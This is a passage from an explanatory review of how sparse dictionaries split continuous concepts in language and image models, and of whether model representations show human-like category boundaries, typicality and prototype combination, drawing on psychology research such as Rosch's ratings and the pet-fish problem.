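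Tiling could use up latents needed for other features. A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. On a circle, each extra latent still lowers the loss a little, and if the circle is common enough, this can lower the average loss more than learning a rare feature would. Say a circular feature occurs on 10% of tokens. With λ at 0.1, going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the loss by about 0.0005 per token on average, or 0.00003 for each new latent. Using a latent for an on-off feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. Adding a latent to the circle therefore lowers the average loss more if the on-off feature occurs less than about once in 29,000 tokens.

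In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it got more latents, and all the others were on-off features. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

They doubt that real dictionaries behave this badly, though. When they also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is four for a circle. A likely reason is that each latent has a fixed cutoff. A longer vector exceeds the cutoff over a wider arc, so no single setting gives short and long vectors the same tiles. Features in real models probably also vary in strength.

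Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. If many latents tiled one shape, neighbouring latents should have almost the same direction, but few did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. This is good evidence against very fine tiling but weak evidence against coarse tiling, because seven latents spaced evenly around a circle, one for each day of the week, would have a similarity of only 0.62 with their neighbours.

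### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the dimensions that contain the manifold, and the whole group is active at every point, so the latents' strengths work like coordinates. The other two are forms of tiling. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together. In *dilution*, several latents cover each stretch redundantly and the groups for neighbouring stretches overlap, so the dictionary uses far more latents than the manifold has dimensions.

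To see when each occurs, the researchers built a benchmark of 48 known manifolds: six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each example was the sum of points from four of the manifolds, in 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents on two million examples, varying k from 3 to 25.

Capture was best near k = 4. At lower values, latents served several unrelated shapes, and at higher values, many redundant latents were active at each point. Even this setting can't have captured everything, because the average shape in the benchmark needs between two and three dimensions, so rebuilding four shapes completely would take about ten latents.

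The researchers then trained five types of dictionary (standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold in the model, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions the shape needed, which points to dilution. This test is slightly unfair, because latents that can't have negative strengths need at least three directions to cover a two-dimensional circle around the origin. But two latents per dimension are always enough, so this can explain only part of the excess.

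On the years helix, the ten most important latents in each dictionary responded to limited parts of the range, and their activity rose and fell smoothly. In most of the dictionaries, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit of the year. A latent for years that end in 7 is active every ten years, in many short stretches of the helix. Someone who saw only a few of its examples might not guess that it is part of a representation of time.

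For days of the week, the researchers sampled points from the space around the circle and coloured each one by its most active latent. Different days had different latents, but the borders between colours depended on the type of dictionary. TopK dictionaries tended to divide the space by angle, whereas ReLU dictionaries with a strength penalty divided it with straight cuts. The model was the same in every case, so these differences must have come from the dictionaries.

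The shape was much more stable. Latents from different dictionaries had poorly matched directions, but their activity matched closely on points from one manifold alone. This agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found for the unstable latents in GPT-2 dictionaries.

### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has scattered a concept over many latents, researchers need a way to find which ones belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents at opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is silent. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is:

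P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢ·sᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured shapes therefore produce groups with positive links, shattered shapes produce negative links, and diluted shapes produce a mixture. Strong links of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same shape.

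On the benchmark, the groups found this way matched the true manifolds. On a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

The comparison with simpler methods covered only three latents from each of three manifolds. Measuring how often one latent is active when another is active worked about as well as the Ising model, while comparing the latents' directions failed. Bhalla and colleagues describe such regrouping as an unreliable workaround, since latents that respond to several things make the links between latents less clear.

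### Regions with archetypes at their corners

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest a different picture of what the model contains. They studied DINOv2, an image model that divides a picture into patches and gives each patch its own vector. They propose that each vector is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place the patch among the animals (mostly rabbit, say), another among the colours (brown) and a third among the textures (fluffy). In symbols, one group contributes:

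z₁·a₁ + z₂·a₂ + … + zₙ·aₙ

The a's are fixed points called *archetypes*, and the z's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The possible mixtures in a group fill a convex region with archetypes at its corners. Adding one point from each region, in every possible combination, gives a set called the *Minkowski sum* of the regions, so Fel and colleagues call their proposal the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

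The proposal builds on Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, using archetypes as prototypes. But archetypes are extreme points, whereas the prototypes in most psychological models are averages. Archetypes are closer to Barsalou's ideals, such as the perfect diet food. In this proposal, a patch belongs to a concept if it is close to an archetype or inside a region. The region has an outer edge but no internal boundary between rabbit and fox.

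Part of the argument comes from how these models work. An attention head, which moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of the patches' *value vectors*, with weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds up its heads' outputs, so the result is a sum of mixtures. This is true of every standard transformer, but the corners of each head's mixture are the current image's value vectors, which change with the image, while prototypes are supposed to stay the same. DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect fixed archetypes as well, because it repeatedly compares images with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. Language model training doesn't normally include such a step.

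Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from DINOv2, which they call preliminary:

- A straight line between the vectors of two patches soon leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to it.
- Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image rebuilt the vectors more accurately than an SAE did.
- Archetypes that were active together formed distinct clusters, as they should if the model has separate groups.

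The first result fits the hypothesis less well than it seems. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside. The result can still fit if different inputs use different groups, but many other geometries would then lead to the same result. The second result is more impressive, although archetypes chosen for one image have much less to cover than a dictionary used for all images.

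The same Minkowski sum can also come from different sets of regions. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions (two groups of three archetypes), but also the sum of three line segments (three groups of two). The hexagon alone doesn't show which description is right. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using earlier layers and attention weights to resolve it.

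Bhalla and colleagues describe another difficulty with dictionaries made of points rather than directions. If an activation is the sum of a day and a temperature, a landmark near it represents something like "a warm Tuesday". The dictionary needs a landmark for every combination and has none for Tuesday alone. To separate the two concepts, it would need separate groups of points whose contributions add up, as in the Minkowski account.

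### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose giving each concept several directions at once. Their *block-sparse featurizers* divide the latents into blocks of equal size b. Each block produces b numbers, which may be negative. In two of the three versions they tested, the dictionary keeps the k blocks with the greatest length:

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²)

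The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers show where on the manifold the input lies. An ordinary latent has only its strength to represent both. A block for temperature could be equally active on a cold day and a hot one, with only the position on the manifold changing.

The researchers tested this on artificial sums of known manifolds. They matched each manifold to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the manifold's variance that block explained. The three versions of the block method explained 93% to 97%, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. A region-based method called MFA explained only 38%, because it treats each activation as coming from one region rather than from the sum of several. Adding up its regions' contributions instead raised this to 88%. The artificial data was built on the block method's own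 assumption, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

The researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe a real activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because naming one block identifies all its latents. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks also require more bits for the numbers inside them, which limits the savings. In DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three, which is some of the best evidence that visual concepts in this model have more than one dimension.

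The clearest case of a dictionary creating false divisions comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covers all orientations. The block's main component completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360° and explains 59% of the block's variance. A second component repeats every 180° and explains 18%. The second component accounts for some puzzling neurons that respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

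In DINOv3, the researchers also found a block whose length followed the amount of sunlight on each of twelve computer-generated objects. They had searched for blocks that followed the lighting, so the result is weak evidence of how typical such blocks are. They suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied to it directly.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) found that blocks split manifolds too. Its artificial data contained 128 features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each example. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best SAE latent. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to between 60% and 65%, but that gain shrank when features tended to occur together, while the block method's score stayed the same.

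Some features were still split across two blocks. The features that split varied across ten training runs, and every feature fit into a single block in at least one run, so the splits don't reflect anything in the data. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent them. When k was 8, twice the number of features present, every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. Both blocks began to learn the same feature at about the same time, became moderately similar, and then moved apart until they were almost at right angles. They therefore captured different axes of the shape, whereas SAE latents tend to cover different stretches. The researchers aren't sure why the blocks moved apart. But k was low enough to discourage both blocks from being active together, so on many inputs only one was, and the dictionary still gave the feature a border. A new selection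 rule, which makes similar blocks compete during training, raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. The researchers used the original rule on DINOv3 and CLIP, and report that most features there were split among several blocks.

### Which borders belong to the model

For temperature or hue, where a latent stops being active seems to depend mainly on the dictionary. The borders moved when researchers changed the type of dictionary, and the loss calculation for the circle predicts that each latent will cover a shorter stretch when more latents are available. So if a latent for warm weather stops being active at 85°F, the model needn't have a category of warm days that ends at 84°F. The continuous shapes were visible in Llama's activations before anyone trained a dictionary on them, so the absence of a natural border along the scale is probably a property of the model.

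It would also be a mistake to count that inactivity as a hole in the latent's coverage. In tiling, a latent becomes inactive because the value has moved into the stretch covered by the next latent, whereas in absorption the S latent is inactive on "short" even though the word still starts with S. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the temperature in small steps. If activity passes gradually from one latent to the next, the latents are probably tiling a range. Absorption is more likely if one particular word turns off a latent that is active on everything around it.

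The model may still have something like categories when it predicts a word. As the temperature being described rises, "hot" eventually becomes more likely than "warm", much as people switch from "green" to "blue". These borders are soft, and they are part of how the model uses words rather than part of its temperature scale. They need not line up with anything in that scale or with the edge of any latent.

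A concept's presence can also be crisper than its value. Apart from a few doubtful cases, a sentence either mentions a temperature or doesn't, even if no sharp boundary separates warm temperatures from hot ones. A block represents the concept's presence by its length and the concept's value by the position inside it.

None of this applies to first letters, since no word starts partly with S. It probably doesn't explain why base64 splits into letters and digits either, because no continuous path connects the two. Birds are a less clear case, because they vary continuously in size and shape, but most of the range between a robin and a penguin contains no real species. A model could therefore represent birds as separate clusters, as one continuous region, or as a region with some parts much fuller than others.

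A continuous representation can also support exact categories. Llama represents the days of the week on a circle, but midnight still divides Monday from Tuesday. The years 1999 and 2000 are neighbours on the helix but belong to different decades. Some of the latents for years respond to particular decades, so their borders might follow the calendar rather than whatever best reduces reconstruction error. To test this, one could move the model's activations along the helix and see whether its answers about decades change more abruptly between 1999 and 2000 than between 1995 and 1996.

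## Category boundaries and typicality inside language models

Researchers can also work without the dictionary and compare a model's own vectors with the data that psychologists collected in the 1970s. If a model represents birds by something like a definition, every bird's vector should contain the defining part to the same degree. If it uses something like a prototype, robins should be near the middle of the birds and penguins near the edge. A model could also do both, as people do with even numbers, so finding typicality in the vectors wouldn't show that membership is graded.

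### Clusters that match human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized Rosch's ratings from 1973 and 1975 and those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared this data with vectors from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they took the *input embedding*, the fixed vector a model looks up for a token before its first layer. They also put the item into the sentence "This is a ___" and took its activation vector from every later layer. If an item had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

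They then used k-means to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. To score the match, they used *adjusted mutual information*, or AMI:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the information an item's cluster gives about its human category, E is the amount expected by chance, and H is the larger of the two groupings' entropies, which sets the maximum. A perfect match scores 1 and a chance match scores about 0. Suppose there are two birds, two pieces of furniture and two clusters of two. Clusters that match the categories give 1 bit of information, and mixed clusters give none. Random pairing produces the matching clusters a third of the time, so E is 1/3 bit, and mixed clusters score −0.5.

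In each model's best layer, AMI was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that was trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Categories also appear early in training. In OLMo-7B, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

It is less clear how much of this structure is already in the input embeddings. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for these embeddings, but their scores for the individual data sets are all 0.29 or lower. *Beyond a Bag of Features* repeated the analysis on eight models and found scores of around 0.1.

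Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture human category boundaries, which seems too strong. A model can group chairs with sofas and robins with hawks without having a particular boundary for furniture. The hard cases are items like bookends, on which McCloskey and Glucksberg's students contradicted themselves. K-means would also draw sharp borders even if the model had none. A more direct test would be to ask models whether bookends are furniture and compare the probability of "yes" with the share of people who said yes.

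The study also reports that models compress categories more efficiently than people do. Its measure adds a grouping's complexity to the average squared distance between items and their cluster's centre. But the researchers measured these distances in the model's space, and k-means chooses clusters to keep those distances small. Human categories were not chosen this way, so they could easily have scored worse even if the model's concepts were much like ours.

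### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Shani and colleagues looked for typicality by measuring the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared these similarities with human ratings using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the correlations for input embeddings. Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word a single vector, and CLIP's text encoder was trained to match captions with pictures.

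| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most models that generate text had correlations below 0.2. BERT's 0.38 comes from the smallest data set, where chance could easily shift a correlation by 0.15. In the layers that gave the best clusters, the correlations were usually weaker, and BERT's fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the layers that best separate categories lose the differences within them.

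Part of the weakness may come from how they calculated the correlations. They mark correlations as low as 0.09 as significant in the 1975 data, which suggests that they pooled all 552 items. Pooling can hide a perfect ordering within each category. Suppose three birds have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to "bird", three pieces of furniture have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to "furniture", and people's ratings follow the same order, with the same three values in each group. The correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 for the pooled items, because every bird is closer to "bird" than any piece of furniture is to "furniture".

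However, *Beyond a Bag of Features* calculated a separate correlation for each category. The values for input embeddings were still weak and scattered around zero, so pooling can't be the main problem.

### Comparing sets of active latents

*Beyond a Bag of Features* also tests whether a sparse dictionary reveals typicality that is not apparent in the dense vectors. It represents each word by its *latent set* (which the paper calls a signature), all the latents with an activation above zero on any of the word's tokens. It compares two words by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If "bird" activates 60 latents and "robin" activates 70, with 30 in common, then 100 different latents are active in total and the similarity is 0.3.

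The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Latent-set similarity was almost uncorrelated with human typicality in most categories. Results were similar for larger models and other dictionaries.

Latent sets did better at recovering the categories themselves. The table gives the AMI at each model's best layer, as a range where the researchers tried several dictionaries.

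| Model | Dense vectors | Latent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Overall, replacing the dense vectors with latent sets didn't help. A few dictionaries for the three largest Gemma models beat the dense vectors, but each Gemma model had six dictionaries, and so six chances to do so.

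Latents may still contain information about typicality. Like the yes-or-no scoring by Klotz and colleagues, latent sets ignore activation strength, which is where a prototype would most naturally appear in a dictionary. The experiment did not compare the activation strength of a category's latent with the typicality ratings.

Absorption could also disturb the ranking by removing the general bird latent from the set for "robin". Dense vectors don't have this problem, but their rankings didn't match the typicality ratings either. They agreed fairly well with the rankings from latent sets in the same layer. So the dictionaries probably didn't destroy a clear typicality signal, at least not one that cosine similarity could have detected.

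### Sorting objects by averages or by neighbours

Another way of extracting vectors from a model gives more favourable results. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow, and asked for the matching word. They recorded the vector at the arrow, just before the model produced its answer. Using descriptions avoids some of the ambiguity of single words like "bat". With 24 solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B supplied the right word for 89% of the descriptions.

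The researchers then used the vectors to sort 962 everyday objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food. In the prototype version, they left out one object at a time, averaged the vectors of the remaining members of each category, and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. This was correct 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText, an older kind of word vector. The exemplar version instead compared the object with every other member of a category K:

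support for K = average of exp(−β·distance) over the members of K

The object went to the category with the most support. This was correct 87.5% of the time.

The gap of about three points is weak evidence that the model stores prototypes, because an exemplar model with a different formula might have done better. The researchers chose the value of β that worked best, which was 100, so the nearest members determine almost all of a category's score. The formula also divides by the size of the category, whereas the generalized context model adds up the similarities. Suppose an object's nearest neighbour is at distance 0.10 in a category of 100, and its next nearest is at 0.12 in a category of 10. If all the other members are too far away to matter, the formula picks the smaller category, even though its member is further away. The calculations also took place outside the model, so they show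 how Llama's vectors are arranged, but not whether Llama compares anything with an average.

A model with strict definitions could pass this test too. If every animal's vector contained an identical "animal" part, the average of the animals would also contain it, and the nearest average would usually be the right one. Xu and colleagues also left out objects that belonged to more than one category. That reasonably gives each object one right answer for scoring, but it removes many of the cases that would show where one category ends and another begins.

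### Typicality in what models write

Models are more sensitive to typicality in their answers than in the cosine similarities. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests of this. In 2021, Kanishka Misra and colleagues tested models on sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human ratings. In 2024, Heyman and Heyman found that ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64.

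Those figures look better when compared with how well a single person would do. Barsalou found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between pairs of people, so one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a large group at about the square root of that, or 0.55 to 0.77. ChatGPT's correlation is within this range, while most of those for the cosines are far below it. The comparison is rough because Shani and colleagues could measure vectors only in models with available embeddings, which excluded ChatGPT.

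Pedrotti and colleagues tested models in Italian, one level below Rosch's categories. They asked 365 people to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. For each thing, they took the kinds that came to mind most and least readily and put each into the sentence "[kind] is a type of [thing]". A model scored a point when the sentence with the readier kind was more predictable to it, so guessing would score 50%.

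Llama 3.1 70B did best, scoring 73% for things with up to five common kinds, 68% for those with six to ten and 61% for those with more. Several smaller models were near or below 50% on the last group. Accuracy also rose with the gap between the two kinds, from 59% to 70% for Llama 3.1 70B, as one would expect if the model had some sense of the human ordering. But people tend to think of common things first, and common phrases are also easier for a model to predict, so the test can't separate typicality from frequency.

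Another result in the same study resembles the basic level in human naming. Given up to ten kinds of fir, for example, models picked "fir" from 187 options 84–98% of the time, but they picked the general category "plant" 38–64% of the time, even though there were only 12 options. However, many of the names contain the answer, as *abete di Natale* (Christmas tree, literally "Christmas fir") does, so this is poor evidence of a privileged level.

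When asked for just one example of a category, models can seem to favor the typical member even more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models and compared their answers in 20 categories with published records of what people say first. For a tree, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's. For a fruit, 14% of people said "orange", but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". The models' answers were mostly ordinary, since 92% were ones that some person had also given.

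According to the paper, this was not a matched experiment, and the 20 categories lean towards those with an obvious best example. Lopsided answers also don't necessarily mean that a concept is narrow. A model that always wrote its most probable word would say "oak" every time, even if "maple" was almost as probable. Still, these models do seem to have a best example of a tree.

### What cosine similarity can miss

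The contrast between answers and vectors suggests that cosine similarity to a category's name is a poor measure of typicality. It weights every direction equally, including those for spelling, grammar and word frequency. A few large coordinates can also outweigh the rest. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first coordinates match.

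Xu and colleagues compared cosine similarity with a rank correlation, which limits the influence of large coordinates by replacing each value with its rank. Using the rank correlation raised Llama 3 70B's agreement with human ratings from 0.71 to 0.77 on a standard set of word pairs rated for similarity, and from 0.67 to 0.76 on a set rated for relatedness. These gains are modest, and a better similarity measure alone probably wouldn't raise a typicality correlation from 0.1 to 0.6.

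Choosing the right direction may matter more. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used human ratings on 52 scales, such as the size or danger of animals. They showed the model the two extremes of a scale and subtracted one vector from the other, for example whale minus ant for size. They then measured how far along this line each item fell. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. So the model represents graded differences between members of a category, and researchers can measure them by asking about them in the prompt and looking along one direction. Researchers could test typicality the same way, by drawing a line from penguin to robin and checking whether hawks fall closer to the robin end than ostriches do.

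The vector for the word "bird" is also an odd substitute for a prototype. People write "bird" when they don't know the species or don't care, and the sentences around it may differ from those about robins. Prototype theory is about the centre of the category, and the vector for "bird" need not be there. *From Tokens to Thoughts* is inconsistent about which of the two it used. Its text describes a comparison with the category's name, but the captions of its detailed results describe one with the centre of a cluster.

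However, some of the mismatch with people may be real. Xu and colleagues also used Llama's vectors to pick the odd one out of three objects. The results matched people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other. Mismatches were most frequent when people had judged by colour. If people consider a robin a good example of a bird partly because of how it looks, a model trained only on text could rank birds somewhat differently, however carefully one measured its ranking.

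### Hierarchies at right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) describe a structure that looks more like a system of definitions. They represent a property such as "is an animal" as a vector. They also represent each member of a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a vector, and the vectors in the set are the corners of a *simplex*, the simplest flat-sided shape with that many corners (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). More complex concepts are *polytopes*, flat-sided shapes built by combining simplices.

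They also propose that a hierarchy shows up as right angles. If u is the vector for "animal" and v is the vector for "bird", the step from u to v is at right angles to u:

u·(v − u) = 0

Therefore u·v = ‖u‖², so "bird" contains exactly as much of the animal direction as "animal" does. Park and colleagues tested this using Gemma's vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy.

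If the pattern continued down to individual species, robins and penguins would contain the same amount of the bird direction, and any difference in typicality would have to be in other directions. This would resemble the dual theory from psychology, with the shared direction as the core. It would also make cosine similarity misleading. If v now stands for "robin" and u for "bird", the cosine between them would be ‖u‖/‖v‖, which depends only on how much else the robin vector contains. A familiar bird could have a low cosine because the model represents many other facts about it, even though its vector contains as much of the bird direction as any other bird's.

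The evidence for this geometry is weaker than it looks, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the polytopes and right angles arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. It shows that random, nonsensical categories also form simplices, and that the same patterns appear with random word vectors from an untrained model.

Right angles can arise without any learning. If the words "robin", "hawk", "cat" and "dog" have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, then the average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average of the two birds is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from the first average to the second is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the first. In these vectors, a robin is no more like a hawk than like a dog. The pattern appears only because the birds are a subset of the animals, and any other pair of the words would produce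 it too.

*Neural collapse* is another reason to expect training to produce definition-like geometry in places. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts work on this effect, in which the final layer of an image classifier moves the examples of each class towards a single corner of a simplex. Under complete collapse, every bird would be at the same point, so none could be more typical than another. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models by treating the next word as the class. But predicting whether the next word is "robin" or "penguin" requires keeping the two apart, so collapse wouldn't necessarily merge all birds.

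Testing a bird direction on words that weren't used to calculate it can help show whether the model learned the direction or whether it is just a product of the geometry. In the example with unrelated vectors, a direction calculated from "robin" and "hawk" has no overlap with a new word such as "penguin". In a model with a real bird feature, the direction should overlap clearly with penguins, finches and cassowaries, and much less with bats. If the overlap is about the same for every bird, the model has something like a definition. If the overlap shrinks steadily from finches to cassowaries to penguins, the feature is closer to a prototype.

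## What happens when concepts are combined

People understand phrases they have never heard before, such as "pet lobster", so a theory of concepts has to explain how they build new concepts out of old ones. This is easy to explain if concepts are definitions, but harder if they are prototypes. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson give the example of a bachelor doctor. If a doctor is defined as someone who has a medical degree and practises medicine, then a bachelor doctor is anyone who meets those conditions and the conditions for being a bachelor. The new category is the *intersection* of the old ones, meaning it contains exactly the things that belong to both.

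### The pet fish problem

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a poor example of a fish and a poor example of a pet, but a good example of a pet fish. This was awkward for prototype theorists, most of whom had borrowed their account of combination from *fuzzy set theory*, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Its usual rule for combining two sets takes the smaller of the two values:

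c(pet fish) = min[c(pet), c(fish)]

If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.3 as a fish, the minimum rule gives it the lower score, 0.3, as a pet fish. Under this rule, it can't score higher as a pet fish than it does as a pet or as a fish.

The original argument relied on intuition, so Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested it using pictures of 48 objects. One group of 20 people rated how well each object fitted an adjective, another rated how well it fitted a noun, and a third rated how well it fitted the two together. The table gives average ratings on a ten-point scale for objects that the whole phrase described correctly.

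| Kind of phrase | Adjective | Noun | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective says little about the noun ("unsliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Adjective fits the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Adjective counts against the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The minimum rule fails in every row, and in the last row it is off by almost half the scale. Multiplying or averaging the two ratings doesn't work either. Taking the larger rating fits the first two rows but not the third.

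Hampton and Jönsson give another example, which suggests that no formula of this kind could work. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle". A formula that used only the shape's ratings for "round", "circle" and "square" would have to give both phrases the same score.

### Whether concepts can be prototypes

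The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996) that concepts can't be prototypes. They say people can form endlessly many new concepts only because concepts are *compositional*, meaning that the parts of a complex concept and the way they are put together completely determine its content. Prototypes aren't compositional, since nobody could work out what a typical pet fish is like from typical pets (cats and dogs) and typical fish (cod and trout). Fodor and Lepore add that many complex concepts, such as "isn't a cat", have no prototype at all.

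One reply is that people combine the contents of prototypes and not their typicality scores. Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, treat a prototype as a list of attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has a weight and a number of votes for each of its possible values. In their illustration, the apple prototype has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. An object's similarity to the prototype is:

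similarity = Σ weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the object)

A brown apple has 30 votes for brown, none of which match the prototype's 30 colour votes. With a weight of 1, colour therefore contributes 0 − 30 − 30 = −60. Shape and texture add about 6, for a total of −54. Adding "brown" to "apple" moves all 30 of the prototype's colour votes to brown and doubles colour's weight. Colour now contributes 2 × 30 = 60, and the same apple scores 66. A red apple goes from 21 as an "apple" to 66 as a "red apple". Each apple fits its phrase better than it fits "apple" alone, and the brown apple gains more, as in the ratings.

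Smith and colleagues then tested the model on fruit and vegetables, using attributes that students had listed. Its predictions correlated with typicality ratings at about 0.70 on average, and at 0.88 for phrases like "red vegetable". It did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", but hardly any of the fruits in the study were white or long, so there was little variation to predict. A more serious limitation is that each adjective in the model changes only one attribute. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so "wooden" seems to change the expected size as well as the material. The model also covers only adjectives combined with nouns, so it doesn't apply to "pet fish", which combines two nouns.

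James Hampton's *composite prototype* model does cover pairs of nouns. As Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe it, a person forms a concept like "pet bird" in six steps:

1. Pool the attributes of pets and birds.
2. Keep any attribute that is necessary for either.
3. Give every other attribute the average of its two weights, counting a missing attribute as zero.
4. Drop the attributes whose weights are now low.
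5. Use general knowledge to remove contradictions and fill gaps.
6. Add attributes from remembered examples.

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, reports that people's descriptions of pet birds lose some attributes of pets, such as being cuddly, and some of birds, such as flying south in winter. The descriptions also gain attributes that neither concept has, such as living in cages.

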